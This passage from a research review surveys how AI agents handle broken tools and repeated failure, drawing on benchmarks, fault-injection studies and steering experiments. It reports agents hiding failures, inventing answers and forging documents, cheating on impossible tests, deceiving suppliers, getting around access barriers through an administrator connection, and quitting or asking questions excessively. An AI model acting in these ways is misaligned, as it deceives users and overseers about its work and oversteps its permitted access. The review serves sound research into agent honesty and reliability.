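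Agents also fail to ask when they should. In one Butter-Bench task, the person who wanted the butter had left their desk, and the robot only had to ask where they were or keep looking. All six models failed every attempt, while the human operators never failed. Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini adapted for robots, made the opposite mistake and asked so many questions that it failed three attempts at the full delivery task.

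The instructions discourage asking for help to some extent. The Butter-Bench prompt told the robot to ask only when a task required it. The prompt on Andon Labs' page for Vending-Bench 2, the current version of the simulation, rules out any help from the company. An agent that has learned from such tests not to ask may also not ask in jobs where somebody would answer, though nobody seems to have checked.

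Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually found a good way to use help, and it kept working instead of quitting. According to AI Digest's profile, its command line was broken when it began writing a serial novel in July 2026, so it pasted the chapters into the chat, and Claude Opus 4.8 formatted, corrected and published them. By mid-October the novel had more than 3,000 chapters.

### What has changed since early 2025

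Theatrical breakdowns became milder during 2025, but not everywhere. In the short robot trials, Claude Sonnet 4 only shouted at the charging dock, but the same model produced the "nuclear payment apocalypse" that summer in Andon Labs' vending business, where the agents had been talking to each other for a long time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model in Butter-Bench but also the Village's most notorious quitter, so a good score on short tasks evidently doesn't predict how an agent will cope with months of setbacks.

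How an agent responds to setbacks depends on its model's release date as well as its family. In the Vending-Bench traces and the Village, Claude models tended to raise alarms and Gemini models tended to express despair. But the researchers picked those traces because they were striking, and Mona, the agent that sent the "EMERGENCY" emails from the Stockholm café, ran on Gemini. Gemini 3 Pro also kept going through setbacks that had stopped Gemini 2.5 Pro.

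The newest models run the simulated business far more steadily. In February 2025, all the models used their tools much less after about 120 simulated days. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Vending-Bench 2, the best models use their tools at a constant rate for a whole year, even though deliveries can now be late and trusted suppliers can go bankrupt. GPT-6 Astra turned its $500 into an average of $15,515 over five runs, with a margin of $1,074 either way. None of those runs collapsed early and ended near $500, because a single one would have raised any usual measure of the margin to about $3,750 or more.

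Andon Labs also gave the agents better note-taking and reminders and explained the scoring more clearly, which must account for some of the progress. The agents still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 a year.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a different kind of failure, in which models deceive their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Haiku had threatened an honest supplier over a delivery that was not missing, whereas Grok kept quiet about a real delivery error because it was in Grok's favour.

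Another recent model treated setbacks as part of a test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 knew that it was being tested and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a set-up, and it took customers' complaints for exam questions. The simulation did include these problems by design, but the model became so cautious that it placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth.

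When blocked, agents have also used unauthorised workarounds. Mona sent emails in colleagues' names, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes other cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on a test of difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that stays within bounds on an impossible task must still report honestly that it could not finish, which is a separate skill.

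Of the agents' old habits, blaming the tool before checking is the best documented as continuing into late 2026, but the evidence comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, an early 2025 model that the Village has kept running. Some of its trouble with typing and browsing was real, according to the profile, but it still needed other agents to show it the logs before it would withdraw a complaint.

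## What do agents do when researchers break their tools on purpose?

Researchers can make a tool or website fail on purpose, which is called fault injection, and compare how the same agent handles the same task with a working tool and with a broken one. Neither the AI Village nor the shops made this comparison. With fault injection, researchers know exactly what failed and when, so they can check the agent's report against it. Engineers have long tested computer systems this way, and Netflix made the practice well known by deliberately causing failures in its own live service.

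Agents do badly in most of these tests. When a tool fails, they often answer as if it had worked, and they overlook silent failures far more often than explicit errors. Researchers learn less about quitting from these tests, because many record only whether the agent completed the task.

### Breaking a search tool, step by step

To test what an agent does when it cannot search the web, a researcher has to give it a task that requires searching, such as finding a supplier's current price for blank T-shirts. Asking for the capital of France would be useless, because the agent could answer honestly from memory.

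The researcher then chooses a fault. The search tool can disappear, return an error code, or return a normal-looking page with the wrong price, which is a silent failure. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, defines a silent error as an incorrect value that reaches the agent partway through a task, which excludes mistakes in the agent's own reasoning or memory. The value might be the price of a nearly identical shirt, or last year's price for the right one. A researcher can also delete a tool's error message before it reaches the model, as may have happened to Gemini CLI. Because error messages can be lost this way, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain between agent and tool.

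What the agent should do depends on when the fault occurs and how long it lasts. If only the first search fails, the agent should try again, but if every search fails, it should eventually stop and say that it could not look up the price. The researcher also has to decide whether to warn the agent that its tools are unreliable. A warning makes the test easier, so a test of ordinary behaviour should leave it out.

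Finally, the researcher compares the agent's last message with what the tool did. Suppose every search failed and the true price is $4.

| Final message | Scored on the price | Scored on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| "The shirts cost $4" | Pass | Fail |
| "The shirts cost $6" | Fail | Fail |
| "Search isn't working. From memory, about $4" | Pass | Pass |
| "Search isn't working, so I can't find the current price" | Fail | Pass |

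A benchmark that checks only the price scores a lucky guess higher than an honest refusal. The researcher should also run the task several times with the search tool working, because agents sometimes make false claims or give up even when it works.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that discourage this kind of deception in its products, so the models may behave better in those products.

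### How often agents hide a broken tool

A year earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a similar test. In it, o3, the model that told the Village about 93 contacts who did not exist, gave deceptive answers in 61% of browsing tasks with broken tools, while the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so in 11%. OpenAI calls an answer deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

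During GPT-5's training, however, OpenAI disabled its tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete the task. The 11% may therefore show how well GPT-5 learned to admit this kind of failure more than how honest it is about failures in general.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 and ten other models on failures that OpenAI had not designed. The researchers wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, economics and law. Most looked simple and involved either reading a file and answering a question or downloading a document and analysing it. The researchers then made each task impossible to complete as requested.

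They use the term "upward deception" when an agent's final report makes a failed task look successful. In symbols, this is

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

where g is the user's goal, R is the final report, τ is the full record of what the agent did and observed, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds only if the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. It contains nothing about intent, so it covers every false success report, including honest mistakes. In practice, GPT-5 acted as the judge and looked for an admission of the failure or of the answer's real source.

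| What the researchers did | What they counted | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the file-reading tool | Answers that did not report the failure | 62.5% | GPT-4.1 27.5%, Kimi K2 97.5% |
| Supplied a file that lacked the answer | Answers that did not report the gap | 76% | Llama 3.1 55%, Kimi K2 90% |
| Made the file unreadable but left a similar one beside it | Undisclosed use of the similar file | 54% | Llama 3.1 2.5%, GLM-4.5 90% |
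| Provided no download tool | Reports that hid the failed download | 72% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 30%, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 97.5% |
| Asked for a document that does not exist online | Reports that hid the failed download | 61% | GPT-5 0%, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 82.5% |

Some agents went further and forged the document they could not download, in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those with a nonexistent document. They saved the forgery under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. GPT-5 often wrote such files too but labelled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

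GPT-5 never hid a failed download when the document did not exist, but it hid the broken file reader in 62.5% of tasks, compared with 11% in OpenAI's test of broken browsing tools. The two teams may have used different settings, and Guo and colleagues' tasks often required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent no room to say it couldn't open the file. When Guo and colleagues dropped the format requirement for three other models, those models hid the problem in 47.5–72.5% of answers, down from 87.5–95%. So a good part of the dishonesty, though far from all of it, came from following the user's instructions too literally.

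Agents hid the problem even more often when the reading tool worked but the file lacked the answer than when a tool was broken. OpenAI found the same pattern with o3. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 61% when its browsing tools were broken. Missing information is evidently enough to produce a false answer, even without a broken tool. An explicit error may help a little, since it gives the agent something definite to report, but the tasks also differed in other ways.

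Many agents detected that information was missing. One agent logged "Dose found: None" for a drug, then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favours answers that look complete, and that models may mistake tool errors for minor glitches because the error messages are brief. The second explanation fits poorly here, because the agent had already recorded that the search found nothing.

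Tests like these deliberately try to provoke false reports, so their rates do not predict how often users will encounter one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds a different check for a later model. The new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations, with users' identities removed, and software labels any deception. This gives more realistic rates, but it is harder to know what happened because nobody broke a tool on purpose.

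### Wrong values and error messages

When a broken tool returns an error message, the agent can report the failure. Silent errors are harder to handle because the tool returns a wrong result without a warning. In *Tools Fail* (2024), one of the first papers on these errors, Sun and colleagues gave language models a faulty calculator, among other tools, and the models often accepted its wrong answers.

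*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared explicit errors with silent failures in longer tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares in a simulation. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families attempted 24 tasks. In each faulty run, one tool call went wrong, usually early on. In runs with an explicit error, the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected the call as if an input's name had changed. In runs with a silent failure, it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

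A language model then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told which runs contained a fault. Its judgments matched a human reader's in 86% of sampled cases.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a run without faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
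| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed input | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

In the first row, agents complained about a good result 26.8% of the time. If they make unfounded complaints at the same rate when there is a fault, some of the apparent detections are luck. The share of agents that noticed a wrong value would then be (0.588 − 0.268) ÷ (1 − 0.268), or about 44%. For explicit errors, which agents treated as a problem in 91.3% of runs overall, the same calculation gives 88%.

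Even a careful person would miss some of the errors that the agents missed. An agent can notice that a car's fuel level exceeds the size of its tank, but it can't tell that a share price is 30% too high unless it has seen the right one.

Even with working tools, the same model given the same task twice left the system in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the faults, only the missing tool clearly made results worse than that baseline. A researcher who measured recovery by comparing each faulty run with a single clean run, and expected them to match, would have blamed the faults for a lot of ordinary variation.

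Wrong values hardly changed the end state, but checking the end state can miss errors. If an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user, the account is unaffected, so a check of the account finds nothing wrong. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) provides more direct evidence of this problem, using silent faults copied from real incidents. In roughly one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace a wrong value, it spread to later steps, and about two thirds of those runs still counted as successes.

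Kraishan added a line to the prompts of two Claude models asking them to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected, but it did not help. They caught wrong values in 59.6% of runs with the line and 60.6% without it. A short warning had worked in *Tools Fail*, but there the model only had to judge one answer, while Kraishan's agents had to carry out a whole task.

This casts some doubt on Anthropic's advice to make Claude check each step with a new screenshot. But the screenshot can contain new evidence, whereas Kraishan's agents only had to reconsider the result they already had.

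Software outside the model can do some of the checking. The checker in *Outcome Monitors* caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured data, but only 6 of 27 that put wrong information in plausible text. Such a checker could reject a negative price for a T-shirt, but it would probably accept a wrong description of the fabric.

More reasoning did not help Kraishan's agents either. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts, though they were more likely to change their next action. Both groups recovered about equally often. The difference in how often they noticed faults was clearest for Qwen and small or uncertain for the other two model families.

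### Tests that count only finished tasks

Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, tested failures closer to those that the Village's agents meet on real websites. They placed a proxy, a program that can alter web traffic, between the agents and the websites of three existing benchmarks. The proxy could replace a page with a connection error, return a server error, or delay the scripts that make buttons work, without any changes to the website or the agent. All the agents in the main experiment ran on GPT-4o.

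| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena: tasks completed | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| WebArena: average steps | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| REAL: tasks completed | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| REAL: average steps | 18.6 | 6.3 | 12.8 |
| WebVoyager: tasks completed | 42% | 2% | 30% |
| WebVoyager: average steps | 17.1 | 24.4 | 19.4 |

These success rates don't show how often agents report false success, because an agent that falsely claims to have booked a hotel and one that admits it couldn't load the page both count as failures.

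On WebArena, network errors led agents to quit early and say so. The average run fell from 12.6 steps to 3.2. Every run takes at least one step, so at most 19% of the runs with network errors can have lasted as long as the normal average. Kara and colleagues write that the agents immediately reported tasks as infeasible, although a person would have refreshed the page.

On WebVoyager, the same model, GPT-4o, kept going. Its scaffold sends it to Google when it meets an error, which worked fairly well for server errors. Kara and colleagues suggest that during network errors the model could not reach Google either and concluded that the task was infeasible. That explanation does not fit the step counts well, because the average run became longer. It seems more likely that the agent spent most of its 30 permitted steps trying pages that would not load. The benchmarks use different websites, so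 the scaffold may not explain the whole contrast, but GPT-4o clearly does not always quit after a network error.

Kara and colleagues then told the agents to refresh the page after a temporary error. On WebVoyager, this raised the success rate with network errors from 2% to 41%, almost its normal level. On WebArena, it rose only from 3.7% to 7.1%. On REAL, the agents persisted for 19 steps instead of 6, but completed four tasks instead of five. Persistence does little good if the agent does not know what to do once the page loads, or if the page never loads.

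Delayed scripts are the closest match in these experiments to the Village's dead "Publish" button, because the page appears but parts of it are missing or don't respond. Across the REAL tasks, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times, the open model Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, and the smaller GPT-OSS, which cannot see screenshots, only 15 times.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) also measured only whether agents completed their tasks, in simulations of scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs (98.75%) when some tool calls timed out and 75 of 80 (93.75%) when some hit a rate limit. Gupta writes that rate limits led agents to abandon tasks instead of retrying, but does not count how often this happened. It can explain at most the five failed runs.

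*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes agents stopping openly in a different job, extracting figures from technical datasheets. The researchers withheld either the tools for navigating a document or those for cross-checking a figure, because they wanted runs that looked correct but had skipped a necessary step. Many runs with GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B stopped instead, leaving only 32 and 21 completed runs, respectively, to study. Stopping may have been right in these cases.

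Agents can also get stuck without stopping. In Kraishan's experiment, they called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of runs after a fault. They nearly always changed something between attempts, and made three identical calls in a row in less than 2% of runs. This is much better than clicking the same wrong spot ten times, perhaps because an agent that sends structured requests can see exactly what it sent.

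None of these researchers counted how many agents stopped while they still had a permitted way to continue, so shorter runs are the best available evidence that faults make agents quit.

### When the agent should stop

Persistence would have helped in WAREX, but it can be a fault elsewhere. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test that starts just after the agent has run into a barrier while working, such as an access-denied error or a content policy, that it should respect. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI created the test after training Astra, so Astra's better result cannot come from training on it.

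Astra still does this in more realistic work. OpenAI had it continue real coding tasks with simulated tool responses. In one task, a user wanted to add fake users to a test workspace. When Astra was denied access through the normal route, it used an administrator's connection to write the users directly into the database. OpenAI's monitor flagged only 34 of about 54,000 such tasks for behaviour at least this serious.

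So a general instruction to try harder after a failure, or to give up sooner, will make agents better at one of these tests and worse at the other.

### Training agents to recover and to admit failure

For *PALADIN* (2025), researchers inserted tool errors into example tasks and trained agents to recover from them. According to Kraishan, this raised the recovery rate from 23.75% to 89.86%. A comparison agent trained only on successful tasks did well when its tools worked but could not recover from failures.

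The training used tool execution errors, so it may help little when a tool returns a wrong price in the right format. The recovery rate also does not measure what the agent reports when recovery is impossible.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were impossible to complete. These included tasks with broken tools, coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access, and questions about missing images. In the coding tests, deceptive answers fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5, and GPT-5 was less deceptive for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not explain the whole drop. GPT-5 also often did not mention that Guo and colleagues' file reader was broken, which suggests that the training did not carry over to every kind of tool.

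Rewarding a model for admitting failure could teach it to give up on difficult tasks it could have completed. In one benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44% for o3. Detecting this kind of quitting would require knowing how many questions GPT-5 declined but could have answered, which the 53% figure does not include.

Developers who cannot retrain a model can still reduce deception by instructing it to be honest. When Guo and colleagues added instructions not to guess or simulate results and to report anything unusual immediately, the deception rate fell from 64% to 25% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 78% to 30% for GLM-4.5. These are large improvements for a small change, but even DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus still hid a quarter of its failures, which is too many for an agent to be reliable.

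OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) proposes having the model follow its normal answer with a confession that lists any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. Training rewards the confession solely for being honest. On its alignment blog, OpenAI compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep any reward it earned by cheating. The model therefore gains nothing by leaving the cheating out of its confession.

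According to the Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, GPT-5 became much more likely to admit misbehaviour, such as cheating on an impossible problem, after it was trained to confess. The Center warns that confessions could lose their value if developers use them to train away the misbehaviour, since a model could then benefit from hiding it.

Confessions could help with the agent that wrote "Dose found: None" and then invented a dose, because it had the information it needed to confess. They would not help with an agent that believed a wrong price from its search tool. A confession also leaves the original answer unchanged, so somebody has to read the confession before acting on the answer.

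The results below come from different models and tasks, so they do not show which fault is worst.

| Fault | Measured response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Broken browsing tool (OpenAI) | Deceptive answer | o3 61%, GPT-5 11% |
| Broken file reader (Guo and colleagues) | Answer that hides the failure | 62.5% on average |
| One explicit error (Kraishan) | Agent treats the result as a problem | 91.3%, against 26.8% with no fault |
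| One wrong value (Kraishan) | Agent treats the result as a problem | 58.8%, against 26.8% with no fault |
| Network error on WebArena (Kara and colleagues) | Tasks completed and steps taken | 3.7% and 3.2 steps, against 12.4% and 12.6 steps with no fault |
| Rate limit (Gupta) | Tasks completed | 93.75%, against 98.75% with timeouts |
| Deliberate barrier (OpenAI) | Attempt to get around it | GPT-5.6 Sol 64%, GPT-6 Astra 19% |

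## Does repeated failure itself change how an agent behaves?

Kraishan broke one tool call in each faulty run and looked at what the agent did next, but in the Village and at the charging dock, the strangest behaviour came after many failures in a row. The tenth failure may differ from the first because an agent that has failed nine times is probably working on something hard. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 20% chance that any attempt fails, and half are hard, with a 90% chance. Even if the agent doesn't change, about 55% of first attempts and about 90% of tenth attempts will fail, because almost every task that reaches a tenth attempt is hard.

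Three other explanations do involve a change in how the agent behaves.

| Explanation | Prediction | What should undo the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The record of errors in the input makes new errors likelier | Accuracy falls as the share of errors in the history rises, even if the task gets no harder | A new session without the errors |
| Persistent memory turns past failures into expectations | An agent with notes about bugs misreads a failure that a fresh copy would read correctly | Removing or correcting the notes |
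| Failure activates a distress-like state inside the model | The agent chooses differently, for instance by cheating or giving up, although it still understands the task | Weakening the state while the text stays the same |

Experiments support the first explanation, at least for models that answer without reasoning first. Experiments also show that outdated memory misleads agents, but the Village's account of how Gemini came to expect bugs is based on observation. For the third explanation, researchers have changed how often models cheat by changing their internal state, but those changes were much larger than the ones failure causes on its own.

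### Wrong sums in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that never gets harder. Each model got a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first sum right nearly every time, but they made more mistakes as the turns went on.

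To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A model that added the right number to a wrong total still got credit, so old mistakes did not automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained errors.

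Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They varied only the history, so their result is causal evidence that earlier errors lead to more errors. They suggest this happens because a language model learns to produce the likely continuation of a text, and a long list of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected by earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. An agent opening a shop has to look back at its earlier steps to know what it has already done, so reasoning may protect it less.

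The researchers also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that self-conditioning, or something like it, contributed to roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (which tests general assistants), 33% in WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (a simulated household). These figures are rough because they depend on judgements about other people's annotations.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar effect in the tool calls of agents that run on small models. The probability that an agent would choose a failing call from four candidates was 0.06 before it had made the call and 0.54 once its input contained the call and the error message. The presence of the call's exact wording accounted for 83% of the increase. The model apparently copies the call because it is in the input, despite the error message beside it.

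Deleting the failed call does not solve the problem, because the agent then has the same input as before and no new reason to act differently. It needs new information, such as a note to try the keyboard.

On a real website, deleting the record of a failure can also do harm. If a failed click left a half-finished T-shirt listing behind, the agent will no longer know about it. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the earlier experiments on self-conditioning had no environment, so they could not separate the effect of reading about an error from the effect of its consequences.

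The Village's 40-action sessions should limit self-conditioning, but Gemini's hundreds of near-identical "I will wait" messages look a lot like an agent copying its own recent output.

A record of failure may also help an agent if it includes the repair. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This correlation doesn't establish that the earlier repair helped, since some types of error may be easier to repair every time.

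### Notes that outlive the fault

A new session removes old errors from the input but not the agent's notes about them. Tekofsky asked whether a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro would also have blamed the buttons in the merch contest. Researchers could test this by giving the same misclick to three copies: one with the notes from the contest, one with no notes, and one with equally long notes about work that went smoothly.

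Gemini's later behaviour suggests that its notes were not the only cause. In December 2025 it recorded that the failures had been its own mistakes, yet in 2026 it was blaming the platform again. If the notes were the only cause, the corrected ones should have prevented this, although Gemini may have lost or condensed them in the meantime.

*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on a related problem. In one case, an agent booked an event in a small calendar service and listed the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renamed the field "guests" and silently ignored the old name. The agent used "attendees" again, even though the current tool definition in its input listed "guests". The service accepted the request and saved an event without participants, and the agent told the user that the event was scheduled.

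The researchers tried several such changes with six models. When the documentation did not explain what a value meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. Experienced agents hardly ever searched the documentation before acting. Even when the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported that the task was done in 347 of their 348 failed runs.

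The experiment shows that memory can lead to false success reports by making agents skip a check. When the researchers wrote the agent's history themselves and included one checking step, most of the harm disappeared because the agents copied the check too. The experiment does not show that notes about bugs make an agent see new ones, since these agents remembered a success.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sentry* that lessons from past failures also mislead agents when the failure is absent, and that agents did better without those lessons in their playbook. For instance, a note that the "Publish" button is unreliable helps while the button is broken but does harm once it works again. Their system therefore keeps such lessons outside the agent's input and retrieves one only when it detects a matching failure.

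Removing a bad note may come too late if the agent has already acted on it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a wrong lesson shapes what an agent does, and the agent then draws the same wrong lesson from the record of what it did. The Village's growing bug lists would fit, but the paper's evidence for the loop is only an association between earlier and later lessons. It has better evidence that stored lessons are a poor form of memory. In seven of nine comparisons, agents that kept raw records of past tasks did better than agents that kept only lessons.

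### Seven rejections and an answer key

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models puzzles and questions, then rejected their answers several times in a row. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration or despair. The score measures only the language of the reply and doesn't show whether a model feels anything.

Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models, scored at least 5 in more than 70% of eight-turn conversations about an unsolvable puzzle. For models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families, the share was under 1%. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth, so a test with a single rejection would have missed most of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash also apologised extravagantly but stayed coherent.

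Training explains at least part of the difference. Before their developers trained them as assistants, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo used such language about equally often. That training made it more common in Gemma and less common in the other two.

The researchers trained Gemma on only 280 pairs of replies to prefer the calm one in each pair, and the share of replies scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3%. Its results in mathematics and reasoning did not suffer. The training was better at preventing breakdowns than at stopping them once they had begun. When the researchers made the model continue a reply that was already extremely frustrated, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or more.

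Repeated rejection can change an agent's choices as well as its language. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections or seven neutral replies, then an opportunity to misbehave. It misbehaved in 65% of cases after the rejections and 49% after the neutral replies.

Repeated rejection made this model much more likely to open a forbidden answer key, raising the rate by 38 percentage points. That accounted for almost all of the overall increase, so rejection can have done little to make the model quit or claim success on an impossible puzzle, which it also had the opportunity to do.

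Rejection caused the extra cheating, but perhaps not through a distress-like state. Measurements of frustration and desperation inside the model predicted misbehaviour, although the frustration score of its text did not. When the researchers directly strengthened desperation inside the model, misbehaviour fell by 4 percentage points, about as much as it did after a random change of the same size. They tested only small changes, so this is weak evidence against a distress-like state as the cause.

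### Tests that no honest program can pass

To study cheating, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents coding tasks in *ImpossibleBench* that they could not pass honestly. They altered tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions. For example, a description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. An agent could cheat, for instance, by treating 7 as a special case or by editing the test, but the instructions told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test.

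On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test expected a wrong value and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming exercises where one test expected a wrong value, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

Repeated failure was not the main reason agents cheated on the contradictory tests. Averaged over all the models, the cheating rate rose from 33% with a single submission to 38% when agents could resubmit after seeing which tests had failed. Some of that increase may have come from agents whose first attempt to cheat failed.

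Letting agents flag the task for a human and stop made much more difference. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had no such option at the charging dock, where every request for help returned the same instruction.

Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks of the same kind for *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, and Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120. Gemini never clearly explained the conflict to the user, although it recognised the conflict in its reasoning every time.

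In an exploratory analysis by Ozer and Nti, repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models that had cheated in the main experiment. Their preregistered test combined repeated failure with a threat of shutdown, but its result did not survive correction for multiple tests. A single sentence of guidance had a larger effect than either kind of pressure. When the instructions said that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs.

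The latest models may be less prone to such shortcuts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports that violations generally became more common with successive model releases, then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. The rates also depend on how easy each benchmark is to cheat on.

### Changing the state inside the model

An agent might cheat after repeated failures because of an internal state, or because it has sensibly concluded that honest attempts will not work. Steering can help separate these possibilities. A model converts its input into lists of numbers, called activations, before it outputs anything. In steering, researchers find a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept such as desperation, then strengthen or weaken that pattern without changing the input text.

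According to Jhaveri and colleagues, strengthening the desperation pattern in Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion concepts raised the rate of reward hacking (getting a good score through an illegitimate shortcut) from 5% to 70%. In a separate test, it raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%. These are large causal effects, but they do not show that failure by itself makes the pattern strong enough to change an agent's behavior.

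In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an activation pattern specific to failure. They had models write stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning an old piano, went well or badly, and computed the average difference in activations between the two. None of the stories involved cheating. The resulting "task badness" pattern grew stronger as a model read that its fix had failed more times, then levelled off after about ten failures.

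The pattern usually grew stronger over the ten turns before Qwen3.6-27B cheated on ImpossibleBench, then faded after the model had tampered with a test. It hardly rose over the same period in runs without cheating. The researchers then steered the pattern in three models.

| Model and task | Cheating without steering | Pattern weakened | Pattern strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first impossible task | 97% | 39% | — |
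| Qwen, second impossible task | 41% | — | 87% |
| Gemma, ImpossibleBench | 42% | 20% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS, solvable problems with a forbidden shortcut | 18.7% | 4.0% | 16.5% |

When the pattern was moderately weakened, Qwen still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but it tried honest fixes for longer. Weakening desperation instead reduced its cheating on the first task only to 64%. This is good causal evidence that an internal response to failure can affect an agent's choices.

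The steering experiment does not show how much of the cheating in ordinary runs comes from this response. The steering was about ten times as strong as the pattern's natural rise before a cheat. In most of Qwen's honest runs, the pattern also reached, at some point, the level at which other runs cheated. In GPT-OSS, it was as strong in honest failures as in runs that cheated.

Weakening the pattern further stopped Qwen from cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly and falsely reported that the test had passed, even right after receiving a message that the test had failed. Training can have a similar but milder side effect. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma towards a joyful character, it became less frustrated but caught 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5%. Developers who train an agent to stay calm should check that it still notices failed tool calls.

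### Do agents need to be selected for success?

The Village's staff have also given their agents impossible goals, such as reducing global poverty, and have not seen them turn to desperate strategies. The staff suspect this is because nobody rewards or selects the agents for succeeding, and the agents probably know it.

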